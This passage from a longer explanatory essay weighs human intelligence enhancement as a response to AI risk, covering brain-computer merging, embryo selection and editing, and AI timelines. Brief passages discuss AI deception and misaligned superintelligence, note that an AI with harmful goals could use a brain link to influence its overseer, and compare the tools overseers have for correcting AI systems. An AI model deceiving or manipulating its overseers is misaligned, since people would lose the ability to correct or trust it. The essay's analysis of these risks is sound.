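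Supporters of merging reply that developers may not build AI that way in time. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that superhuman AI was coming unless people destroyed themselves first, and that two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict. He thought a merge was probably the best outcome because it would put people and AI on the same team. He also thought it had already begun, because phones and social media were influencing what people did and felt. Neuralink's automated surgery and Merge Labs' plan to avoid implants in brain tissue would weaken Russell's objection about surgery, but not his main objection, that people should not have to change their brains to be safe from a product.

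The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that people who replaced more and more of their brains with AI components might cease to exist, even if whatever remained still behaved like them. Nobody knows whether a computer chip can support consciousness, or how much of a brain can be replaced before the original person is gone.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, a leading supporter of merging, thinks that a person is essentially a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material just as it survives the constant replacement of the body's molecules. Schneider answers that if a machine copied that pattern while the person was still alive, two people would have it, and they could not both be the original. Replacing the brain gradually avoids this problem, but it does not settle whether the result would be conscious. Her objection is weaker against an implant that only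 adds a connection and leaves the brain as it is, but a person with that kind of implant would still think at the old speed.

Merging is also a problematic safety strategy because a direct connection would give an AI with harmful goals a new way to influence the person who is supposed to control it. A person could work safely through a screen with an AI whose goals are good. Supporters could reply that AI systems might learn what people want more accurately from their brains than from their words. That would help with alignment, but only if the system could tell a passing impulse from something the person had thought over and still wanted.

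## Choosing or editing embryos for higher intelligence

Some people would rather change who is born than use training, drugs or implants on a brain that has already developed. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* cites twin studies in which genetic differences account for 41% of the variation in general mental ability at age nine and 66% at 17. A child with a favourable mixture of genes would keep the advantage for life without practising. Far transfer, the weak point of brain training, would be less of a problem because the aim is to raise general ability rather than skill at one task.

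### How embryo selection works

Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so a couple's embryos differ from one another. Choosing between them takes four steps:

1. Doctors collect eggs from the woman and fertilise them in a laboratory, a procedure called in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A typical cycle produces about five usable embryos.
2. After a few days, the laboratory takes some cells from each embryo and *genotypes* them, which means reading the DNA at many places where people commonly differ.
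3. Software turns each genotype into a *polygenic score*, a prediction of a trait made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
4. The parents choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each *b* is the estimated effect of one copy. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. According to *Embryo editing*, the strongest variant in a 2015 study of reasoning ability had an effect of only about half an IQ point.

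### How much the best embryo would gain

On average, the embryo with the highest score will have an advantage over a randomly chosen one of

expected gain = *i*(*n*) × *s*

Here *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. The other factor, *i*(*n*), depends only on the number of embryos, *n*. It is the average value of the largest of *n* numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the gain in IQ points for two values of *s*.

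| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain if *s* = 1.6 | Gain if *s* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon add little to the gain. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles it, and no couple can produce 1,000 by IVF. A better score raises *s*, which increases the gain from any number of embryos.

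The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman assumed the larger spread in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples and found that selecting from ten embryos gave a gain of about 11.5 points. Nobody had a score that good, so they were estimating what a future one might achieve. Even so, they expected selection alone to have a significant but probably not drastic effect on society over 50 years.

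In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, simulated the embryos each pair could produce, and used a real polygenic score to predict the embryos' IQs. The best of ten embryos had a predicted IQ about 3 points above the average embryo's, and the best of five about 2.5. These gains correspond to an *s* of about 2.

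Chance can still put an individual child's IQ far from these averages. Karavani and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which selection raises the expected IQ from 100 to 106 and the parents' own abilities help narrow the prediction. The child's IQ would still have a 95% chance of being anywhere from 88 to 125, and about a one in four chance of being below 100. The researchers also tested a score for height, a much more predictable trait, on 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family's average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

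### What today's scores can predict

Most tests of polygenic scores compare unrelated people, but parents choosing an embryo need to compare siblings. This difference matters a lot for intelligence, because parents who pass on favourable variants also tend to have more education and money, which help all their children alike. A score picks up some of this family advantage, which doesn't help parents choose between embryos that would grow up in the same home.

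Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, used data on British twins to measure how much predictive power polygenic scores lose within families. Among unrelated adults, the correlation between the score and general mental ability was 0.30. When the researchers compared non-identical twins with each other, it fell to 0.15. For adult height, the correlation fell only from 0.61 to 0.53.

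About half of the genetic variation in a population lies within families, so a correlation *r* between siblings translates into a spread of roughly

*s* = 15 × *r* × √½

With *r* = 0.15, *s* is 1.6, and the best of ten embryos gains about 2.5 points. Because the twin sample was small, the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points. An *s* of 7.5 would require a correlation of 0.71, nearly five times what Lin and colleagues found.

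Genetic scores have improved a little. *Charting the cognitive development of children* combined genetic data on intelligence with data on years of schooling, and explained 12% of the differences in general ability among unrelated 25-year-olds, a correlation of 0.35. If half of that correlation remains within families, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 3 IQ points. But Okbay and colleagues reported in 2022 that a score for cognitive performance kept about 82% of its strength within families, which would raise the gain to nearly 5 points. Researchers have not settled which figure is more accurate.

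Studying more people can also improve this kind of score only up to a limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses an estimate from siblings that common variants explain at most 14% of the differences in IQ. Choosing among ten embryos with a perfect score based on these variants would gain about 6 points, less than the average change of 8 points when one person retakes an IQ test a month later. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the limit at 9 points, but relies on an estimate from unrelated people. The 6-point limit may be too low if it is based on short, inaccurate tests, because random errors in a test make genes look less important than they are.

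Companies claim more. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), the US company Nucleus Genomics sells predictions of embryos' intelligence, height, eye colour and risk of about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain from selection would be about half that, or 7 points, because parents who did not select would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one.

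Another seller tested its own score on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and reported a correlation of 0.36 with their results on a short reasoning test, or about 0.45 after correcting for the test's inaccuracy. These figures imply a gain of 6 or 7 points. The correction is reasonable in principle, but the company keeps secret how it builds the score, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

All these figures are for people of European descent, who make up most of the participants in the underlying studies. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that scores predict best in populations that resemble the original participants. When the same seller tested its score on American children, the effect was 66% as large in African Americans as in European Americans, and 59% as large in a small group of East Asian Americans. At those rates, a gain of 2.5 points would shrink to about 1.6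 points in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

### Small gains at the extremes

Sellers can make a small average gain sound impressive by describing it as a change in risk. About 2.3% of people have an IQ below 70. If selection moved the whole bell curve up by 2.5 points, that share would fall to 1.5%, and a company could advertise a one-third reduction in the risk of intellectual disability. But most of the children who crossed the threshold would move only from just below it to just above it, with little change in their lives.

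Advocates can use the same arithmetic to make a better argument about very high IQs. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 2.5 points, about one in 430 selected children would, which is 1.7 times as many. But the effect on a country would depend on how many parents took part. If 3% of births came from selected embryos, the average IQ of that generation would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

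### Repeated selection

Shulman and Bostrom discussed *iterated embryo selection*, a way to get larger gains by producing several generations in the laboratory. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Only embryos from the last round would grow into children. *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes their estimate that each round would take six months or less.

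If every round added 2.5 points, ten rounds would add 25 points in five years. The real total would probably be lower, because selection reduces the genetic variation left to select from, and each new mixing of the DNA weakens the connection between the variants in the score and the genes that affect intelligence. Inbreeding is another danger, because it makes children more likely to inherit two copies of variants that are harmless in a single copy. To avoid that, the scientists would need many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the couple who raised them.

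The first step is ordinary embryo selection, which clinics can do now. *Iterated embryo selection* says the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown this way, but by the end of 2025 nobody had produced a child from human ones. An egg or sperm also needs the right *epigenetic state*, the pattern of chemical marks that determines which genes are active. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey by an advocate of these technologies, treats getting these marks right as a central problem. An embryo with an excellent score could still fail to develop normally if the marks were wrong.

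### Editing many variants at once

Editing would not depend on which embryos a couple produces. *How to Make Superbabies* argues for moving beyond selection because its gains level off as the number of embryos grows. Even by the essay's fairly generous estimates, selection adds about 6 IQ points with ten embryos and only 11.5 with 200. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can find a chosen stretch of DNA and change it. If an embryo carried 100 unfavourable variants, each lowering IQ by 0.2 points, correcting them all would in theory add 20 points.

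To edit embryos for higher intelligence, scientists would first have to know which variants to change. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant in the genetic score for intelligence may have no effect itself but lie close to one that does. Selection still works because the chosen embryo inherits the whole stretch of DNA, whereas editing only the variant in the score would have no effect.

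Errors also add up. If each of 100 edits had a 99% chance of going as planned, all 100 would succeed in only 37% of embryos. An editing tool can cut in the wrong place, and in experiments on human embryos, some cells lost a large piece of a chromosome even when the cut was in the right place. An edit may also take hold in only some cells, so a test of a few cells could miss a fault elsewhere in the embryo.

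The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018. He had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV by disabling a single gene, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Two American companies, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, came to public attention in 2025 with plans to edit embryos. Both said they aimed to prevent inherited disease and would start with research on safety. Neither had announced a pregnancy by the end of that year. Nobody has shown that a human embryo can be edited safely at even ten places, let alone hundreds.

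### Side effects and extreme predictions

Most genetic variants influence more than one trait. Carmi Lab, one of the groups behind the 2019 study, warns in *Questions and answers on our paper* that higher IQ is genetically correlated with autism and anorexia. Parents could screen for these risks too, but each additional trait would reduce the gain in IQ, because the embryo with the best score for one trait is seldom the best for another. The company with the secret method found no increase in autistic traits among American children with high scores, which is mildly reassuring for ordinary selection, where the changes are small.

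Family studies have also produced a result that nobody can explain well. In an analysis of British data by Young and colleagues, variants that seemed to raise a child's intelligence when the child inherited them often seemed to lower it when only the parents carried them, with a correlation of −0.59 between the two effects. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* treats this as a sign of hidden distortions in the data, not as proof that the genes really work in opposite directions. The same distortions could also affect the scores that parents use.

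Predictions about extreme enhancement require much more extrapolation. Nautilus' *Super intelligent humans are coming* starts from the finding that thousands of variants influence intelligence. Suppose there were 5,000, all with equal effects, and each of a person's two copies had an even chance of being the better version. Inheriting them would be like tossing 10,000 coins. People would get 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Simply adding up the effects would give that person an IQ of more than 1,000, but it is unclear what such a score would mean.

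Lin and colleagues found that ability rose steadily with the polygenic score across the range in their sample. This supports adding up genetic effects for people like those in the sample, but it is little evidence about combinations of genes that no human has ever had. Advocates reply that farmers have bred animals far beyond their ancestors' natural range. Modern broiler chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, but many have leg and heart problems as a result.

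### Ethical objections

A future child can't consent to being selected or edited as an embryo. Defenders of selection answer that nobody consents to their genes, and that if the parents had picked another embryo, a different child would have been born. It is hard to say that a choice harmed someone who would otherwise not exist, a difficulty philosophers call the *non-identity problem*. This reply is much weaker for editing, which can injure an embryo that would have become a healthy person. That person could also pass an editing mistake on to their children.

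Children may also suffer from their parents' expectations. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) warns that parents may treat a selected child as a product and that people with unwanted traits may face more stigma. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues instead that parents have a moral reason to select the child likely to have the best life. Even if he is right, a predicted gain of two or three IQ points is weak evidence about how good a child's life will be.

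Access would probably be unequal, because IVF is expensive and the scores work best for people of European descent. The benefits would go mainly to families who already have advantages. Supporters could answer that governments might pay for the procedure and that rich parents already buy private schooling. At present the inequality would be modest, since the likely gain is smaller than the average of 3.4 IQ points from an extra year of education. It would become much more serious if repeated selection or editing worked.

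In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, Ball (2026) criticises companies that let parents pick the embryo they find most acceptable. The eugenics movement of the early 20th century led to forced sterilisation and, in Nazi Germany, to mass murder. Defenders say that parents choosing freely is very different from a state deciding who may have children. But parents can face pressure even without a law. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that the companies push parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life, and parents who would rather not select may fear leaving their child behind.

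Demand could be considerable. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, describes a study in which 61% of people were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease, although they favoured screening for disease more when asked in general terms.

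### The law

Parents in the United States may legally choose an embryo by its predicted IQ. Professional bodies there and elsewhere advise against it. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* notes that such screening is not standard care in fertility clinics. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless. Ishii wants policymakers to consider a ban, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that appear in adulthood.

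Britain lets clinics test embryos for serious medical conditions but not select them for intelligence. Germany is stricter and allows testing only where there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth.

The rules on editing embryos are tighter than those on choosing them. British and German law forbid clinics to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and China made it a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start such a pregnancy. A company could move to a country with weaker rules, but it would still have to solve the scientific problems.

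### Two decades to wait

A child conceived in December 2026 will turn 18 in 2045 and, after a typical education, might finish a doctorate in about 2054. A better polygenic score published in 2030 would not help that child, because the parents would already have chosen the embryo. AI systems made their large gains on Humanity's Last Exam in under two years. Even if embryo selection added 10 IQ points, people could not match AI's rate of improvement with a method that takes a generation to show results.

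There is also no reason to think that a few IQ points would let people match AI in mathematics or chess, where machines have already passed the most gifted people alive. Higher general ability could be more useful for understanding and checking AI's work, as people who want smarter humans to make AI safe hope it will be. But the selected children can help only if people still do that work when they grow up. The more powerful methods would take even longer. If scientists learned to make safe human eggs and sperm from stem cells in 2030 and then spent five years on ten rounds of selection, the first children would reach adulthood in about 2054.

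## Smarter people as a way to make AI safe

Some supporters of human enhancement want enhanced people to compete with AI systems and keep up with their abilities. Others want governments to halt AI development so that enhanced people have time to solve alignment. The first proposal would require people to improve as fast as AI does, while the second would only require them to solve alignment before the halt ended.

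Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject enhancing people to compete with AI but support enhancing them for research. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they argue that even a twenty-year head start would not have let the builders of a cyborg horse keep up with the first Model T. They expect brain implants to fall behind in the same way. If an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI system could control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

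But making people smarter is too slow only because AI keeps advancing. If governments banned AI development, researchers could take as long as they needed to make people smarter.

### The case for smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the research plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the online material for their book. It rests on four claims:

- Alignment is solvable, but it is beyond today's researchers.
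- Smarter people would have a better chance of solving it.
- People share motives that machines lack, so enhanced people would be safer than equally capable AI systems.
- A halt in AI development can buy the years or decades that the work would take.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's complaints is that today's researchers can't tell whether they have found a solution. The two compare these researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Physicists now know how to do it. Understanding nuclear physics ought to feel different from an alchemist's excitement, but the alchemists fooled themselves again and again. Most scientists who make this mistake find out when an experiment fails, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so there would be no second attempt.

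Proponents cite Einstein as evidence that a person can get a hard problem right with very little feedback. He worked out general relativity from a few hints, decades before satellite clocks confirmed it. People somewhat smarter than Einstein might notice when they were making excuses for a favourite theory. They would still make mistakes, but they would know how far to trust their own ideas.

Einstein is a less reassuring example than he seems. In 1911 he predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. In 1915 he corrected the error by thinking, before astronomers had managed to measure the effect, but he would have failed if he had needed to be right in 1911.

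A common objection is that somebody with an IQ of 200 could no more control a superintelligence than a child could control an adult. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the researchers would have to align the system, by building it with good goals from the start, rather than outwit and control it.

The plan would still require people a step or two beyond Einstein, a far larger gain than the few IQ points that parents can expect from choosing an embryo today. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they recommend it as one of several things to try during a halt.

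### The reversal test

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment at the same institute for seven years. He then concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive is smart enough to solve it, according to Mother Jones (2026). He now promotes *human intelligence amplification* (HIA), by which he mainly means large gains of 30 to 50 IQ points. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he defends it with the *reversal test*, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to expose people's bias towards keeping things as they are. His version goes like this:

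1. Would making people less intelligent reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity? He thinks not.
2. How likely is it that the present level of intelligence happens to be the best one? Not very likely.
3. Raising intelligence would therefore probably reduce the risk.

Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not really a proof. Some people would say that lower intelligence would reduce the risk, because less able researchers would take longer to build dangerous AI. The present level of intelligence could also be the best one for a reason, just as people's present height is best for their houses because builders make doorways and shelves to suit it. If everybody grew or shrank by 30 centimetres overnight, they would bang their heads or be unable to reach the shelves.

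In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collects the arguments against his own view. One is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden rise in intelligence could leave regulators unable to deal with the cleverest people they regulate. This objection is weaker if intelligence rises slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

The test also assumes that intelligence can rise without upsetting anything else. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The child might do little harm if it also had an adult's self-control, but otherwise the result would be a disaster. People who became much cleverer without becoming wiser might be dangerous in the same way. The reversal test gives opponents of enhancement a reason to explain what is special about the present level of intelligence, but it can't show how much safety a given gain would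 bring.

### Would intelligence be enough?

One reader of Benson-Tilsen's second essay doubts that a shortage of intelligence is the problem. The reader estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and says that almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI, citing the mathematician Terence Tao as one who isn't. The estimate assumes a worldwide average of 100, and corrections in the same discussion lower it to roughly six or seven million, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number. Benson-Tilsen replies that good strategic judgement probably needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified, so more intelligence would help people who already have those traits. He hopes that if enough people are enhanced, some will have the whole combination by chance.

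If overconfidence is the main weakness of today's researchers, it also has cheaper remedies. A laboratory could pay outsiders to attack its safety claims, or require researchers to write down in advance what result would prove them wrong. De Prony's office caught mistakes without cleverer clerks by having every calculation done twice. These measures could make it harder for researchers to believe in a bad theory of alignment, though they won't produce a new one.

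Experiments may also matter more than genius. Researchers can test their methods on AI systems too weak to be dangerous and learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a method can work on a weak system and then fail on the first one strong enough to kill everyone. The usefulness of the experiments depends on how much changes as systems become more capable, which nobody can measure in advance.

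Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to possible funders and researchers, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that smarter people could design better treaties, laws and professional rules. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would leave companies with less of an excuse to hurry towards superhuman AI. But governments with opposing interests would still have to accept even a well-designed treaty and trust each other to keep it.

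### Faster research on dangerous AI

Some people in a smarter generation would work on making AI more capable rather than on safety. Benson-Tilsen divides this research into two kinds. "Red" research runs ideas that already work on a very large scale, so it needs data centres and a lot of money. "Blue" research looks for new ideas and may need only a few people with ordinary computers. Smarter people would speed up Blue research more, because it depends more on ideas. Governments would also find it harder to detect and stop.

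The effect on safety depends on which research speeds up more. Suppose that at today's pace, alignment would take *A* years and dangerous AI would take *D* years. Enhanced people make alignment research *a* times as fast and research on dangerous AI *d* times as fast. Alignment is finished first only if

*A*/*a* < *D*/*d*, which is the same as *a*/*d* > *A*/*D*.

If solving alignment would take 30 years and building dangerous AI 15, enhanced people would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as AI development for alignment to come first. Doubling the speed of both would bring dangerous AI in seven and a half years and alignment in 15, so alignment would still come too late, and everyone would have less time to prepare.

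Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to fear that smarter people would help alignment less than capability research. Capability research is easier to divide among many people, one advance often leads quickly to the next, and the work pays well. Alignment seems to depend more on rare insights, so it benefits mainly from a few extraordinary thinkers, while capability research can also use many fairly clever people. On that view, a small rise in intelligence across the population is nearly the worst kind of enhancement for safety, and it is the kind that embryo selection could most easily produce.

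He also argues the other side. Building an AI that helps people requires more understanding than building one that harms them, just as healing a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one open, so extra intelligence should help the good outcome more than the bad one. Smarter AI researchers might also realise sooner that they were building something deadly. And if many obviously brilliant people warned against it, those who carried on would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance.

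There is some evidence that understanding the danger is not enough to make people stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in April 2025 that researchers do not understand AI models well enough to rule out harmful behaviour such as deception (quoted in Mother Jones), but Anthropic has continued to build more capable models. Benson-Tilsen accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when they have a reason to, though he expects this to become harder as the danger gets closer and easier to see.

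### Whether enhanced people could be trusted

Yudkowsky and Soares say people come "pre-aligned". They argue that enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else, and that others could usually follow their reasoning. They worry that enhanced people might seize power, but think the risk is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic to begin with, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives.

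Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, takes almost the opposite view in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025). Human beings want status, pleasure and power, he writes, and clever ones already plot, betray each other and pretend to share their superiors' goals. Power tends to make them worse. He also thinks that people have much better tools for correcting an AI system than for correcting another person:

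| What an overseer might want to do | With an AI system | With an enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reasoning behind a decision | Partly, from written steps and internal signals | Hardly at all |
| Return to an earlier version | Yes | No |
| Test identical copies in different situations | Yes | No |
| Decide what the learner sees | Largely | Only to a small extent |
| Find out how a new design behaves | Soon after training | After about 20 years |

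Someone who finds a dangerous AI model can delete or retrain it. Millidge asks what anyone would do if a tenth of the enhanced children grew up to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Imprisoning them for life or trying to brainwash them would be monstrous.

The table lists the tools that exist, but it can't show whether they are good enough. Millidge says that people's current control over AI systems is probably far from sufficient. He also thinks people learn their moral values mostly through culture and language, and that language models have learned these values well from text. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system trained to sound friendly need not *be* friendly. A person can certainly describe kindness without being kind, as con artists do.

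The two proposals also differ in scale. Millidge considers investors spending as much on enhanced people as they do on data centres. At a very rough $100,000 for each child, a trillion dollars a year would pay for ten million births, and society would soon depend on what those people decided. Yudkowsky and Soares want a team of researchers only modestly smarter than the best today. A small team would be easier to supervise, but it would also put a great deal of power in a few hands.

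The most promising method, enhancing embryos, makes their safeguards hard to apply. A committee could choose adults with a record of generosity and enhance them, if it knew how, but embryos have no record to judge. Institutions could only pick the trustworthy people 20 years after they were born, and some of the most gifted might prefer to become musicians or work for an AI company instead of working on AI safety. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone could use the technology, which would mean that untrustworthy people were enhanced too. He thinks restricting it would be impractical and unfair.

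A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* proposes offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also agree to have their moral character enhanced. The reader admits that somebody would have to decide what counts as an improvement. Kindness would also be harder to produce through genes than intelligence, because scientists know less about how genes affect character.

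### Letting AI do the research

Many AI researchers would rather use AI systems to solve alignment than wait for smarter people. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that society needs a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates. The reader who proposed moral enhancement suggests making AI safe first, then using it to develop human enhancement faster and perhaps more safely.

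Yudkowsky and Soares have two objections. The first is that an AI system able to solve a problem that the best human researchers have failed to solve would already be clever enough to be dangerous. The second is that people don't know what a correct solution looks like, so they can neither train a system to find one nor check the one it produces.

Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help solve a problem that people had failed to solve for more than 150 years. But a program could check that proof only because mathematicians had stated exactly what they wanted proved, and nobody has done the same for alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is strongest against handing the whole alignment problem to AI, and much weaker against using AI for parts of the work with results that people can test, such as finding faults in software or repeating a published experiment.

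The problem of checking solutions also affects the plan to rely on smarter people. If ordinary people can't tell whether an AI system's solution is safe, they can't tell whether a solution from people far cleverer than Einstein is safe either, and would have to trust the people who produced it. Much of the plan therefore depends on the claim that people share motives which machines lack. That claim has to be true of these particular people, and everyone else has to be able to see that it is.

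### Building biological superintelligence instead

A more radical proposal is to make superintelligence out of human minds. The essay *Biological superintelligence* lists four routes: detailed software copies of human brains, brain implants, software that imitates the brain more roughly, and living brains enlarged or improved by genetic engineering. It argues that any of these would avoid the problem of aligning AI if it arrived before AI became as generally capable as people. The essay suggests that weaker AI could speed up the necessary science.

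Critics of a version on another site, also called *Biological superintelligence*, doubt that the problem would disappear. No human brain is superintelligent, so engineers would have to change one or add a machine to it. Changing the brain might change the values that were supposed to make it safe. Adding a machine would leave a person working with an AI system that somebody would still have to align.

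Another critic asks readers to imagine an immensely powerful, immortal dictator. Making enhancement available to everyone would prevent a monopoly, but one critic compares this to handing out nuclear weapons. Software copies of people would face a special problem, because whoever owned the computer running them could do anything to them.

One of the critics does see some advantages. A biological mind would probably improve itself more slowly than software, which would leave time to notice trouble. It would also probably be conscious, so even if it replaced humanity, somebody would still be there to enjoy the future. Another reader replies that a tyrant who left some people alive would still be better than an AI system that killed everybody, which is true, although both outcomes would be disasters.

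### A generation against the forecasts

Anyone enhanced as an embryo has to grow up before doing research. Millidge allows 15 to 30 years to develop the technology on a large scale and at least 20 more for the first children to grow up. Including some time for the research itself, his total is 40 to 50 years. A more hopeful estimate in the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that powerful embryo technology could take 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding, but the children would still need two decades to grow up.

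Many forecasts for AI are far shorter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow its development. This means AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028.

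The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their boldest forecast, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%. Most of their methods now put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. However, several of these methods depend on METR's estimate for a single company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

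Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) hosted him and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. He doubts that AI systems could improve themselves enormously without a growing supply of computer chips. But even he gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

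A simple model shows what such dates mean for a plan that takes decades. Suppose that in every year there is the same chance, *h*, that extremely capable AI arrives, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*

| Chance of arrival each year | Even odds of arrival by | Not yet here at the end of 2045 | 2054 | 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2095 | 83% | 75% | 67% |
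| 5% | 2040 | 38% | 24% | 13% |
| 10% | 2033 | 14% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2027 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A child conceived now would turn 18 in 2045 and might finish a doctorate in 2054. Millidge's shortest estimate gives a date of about 2066. A yearly chance of 5% fits Erdil's median, and 50% roughly fits the AI Futures Project's forecast. A figure much closer to 1% fits Benson-Tilsen's estimate, reported by Mother Jones, that AI has about a 20% chance of turning against humanity by 2050. They are forecasting different events, and none of them thinks the chance is the same every year. Still, the enhanced researchers would probably arrive too late if Erdil's median is right, and almost certainly too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right.

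Benson-Tilsen answers this objection in *FAQ: isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* AGI is artificial general intelligence, and reprogenetics means choosing or changing the genes of future children. He agrees that the method would be nearly useless if AGI came within 15 years, but he thinks people are too confident that it will. In his view, current systems mostly reproduce skills that people demonstrated in their training data and are still poor at creating new ideas. That argument has become harder to make since Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although success in mathematics, where a program can check each step, doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

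He also argues that hurrying is worthwhile even if AI will probably come first. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra work now could bring that forward to 40. The gain is the chance that dangerous AI would have arrived in the ten years between:

(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

This is about five percentage points if the yearly chance is 5%, and about one if it is 10%. Even one percentage point matters a great deal when everybody's life is at stake. But this calculation assumes that the enhanced people are sure to succeed. If they had a one in ten chance, five points would shrink to half a point, and other uses of the same money might do more.

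Enhancing adults would remove the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be faster. Geneticists already have data on large numbers of people, whereas a researcher who tried a new treatment on an adult brain might wait a year to learn about one patient. Researchers could use animals to test whether the treatment was safe, but not whether it made a person better at mathematics. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach. He would probably join an adult enhancement programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed, but without one he expects this approach to take decades too.

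### A long pause has to come first

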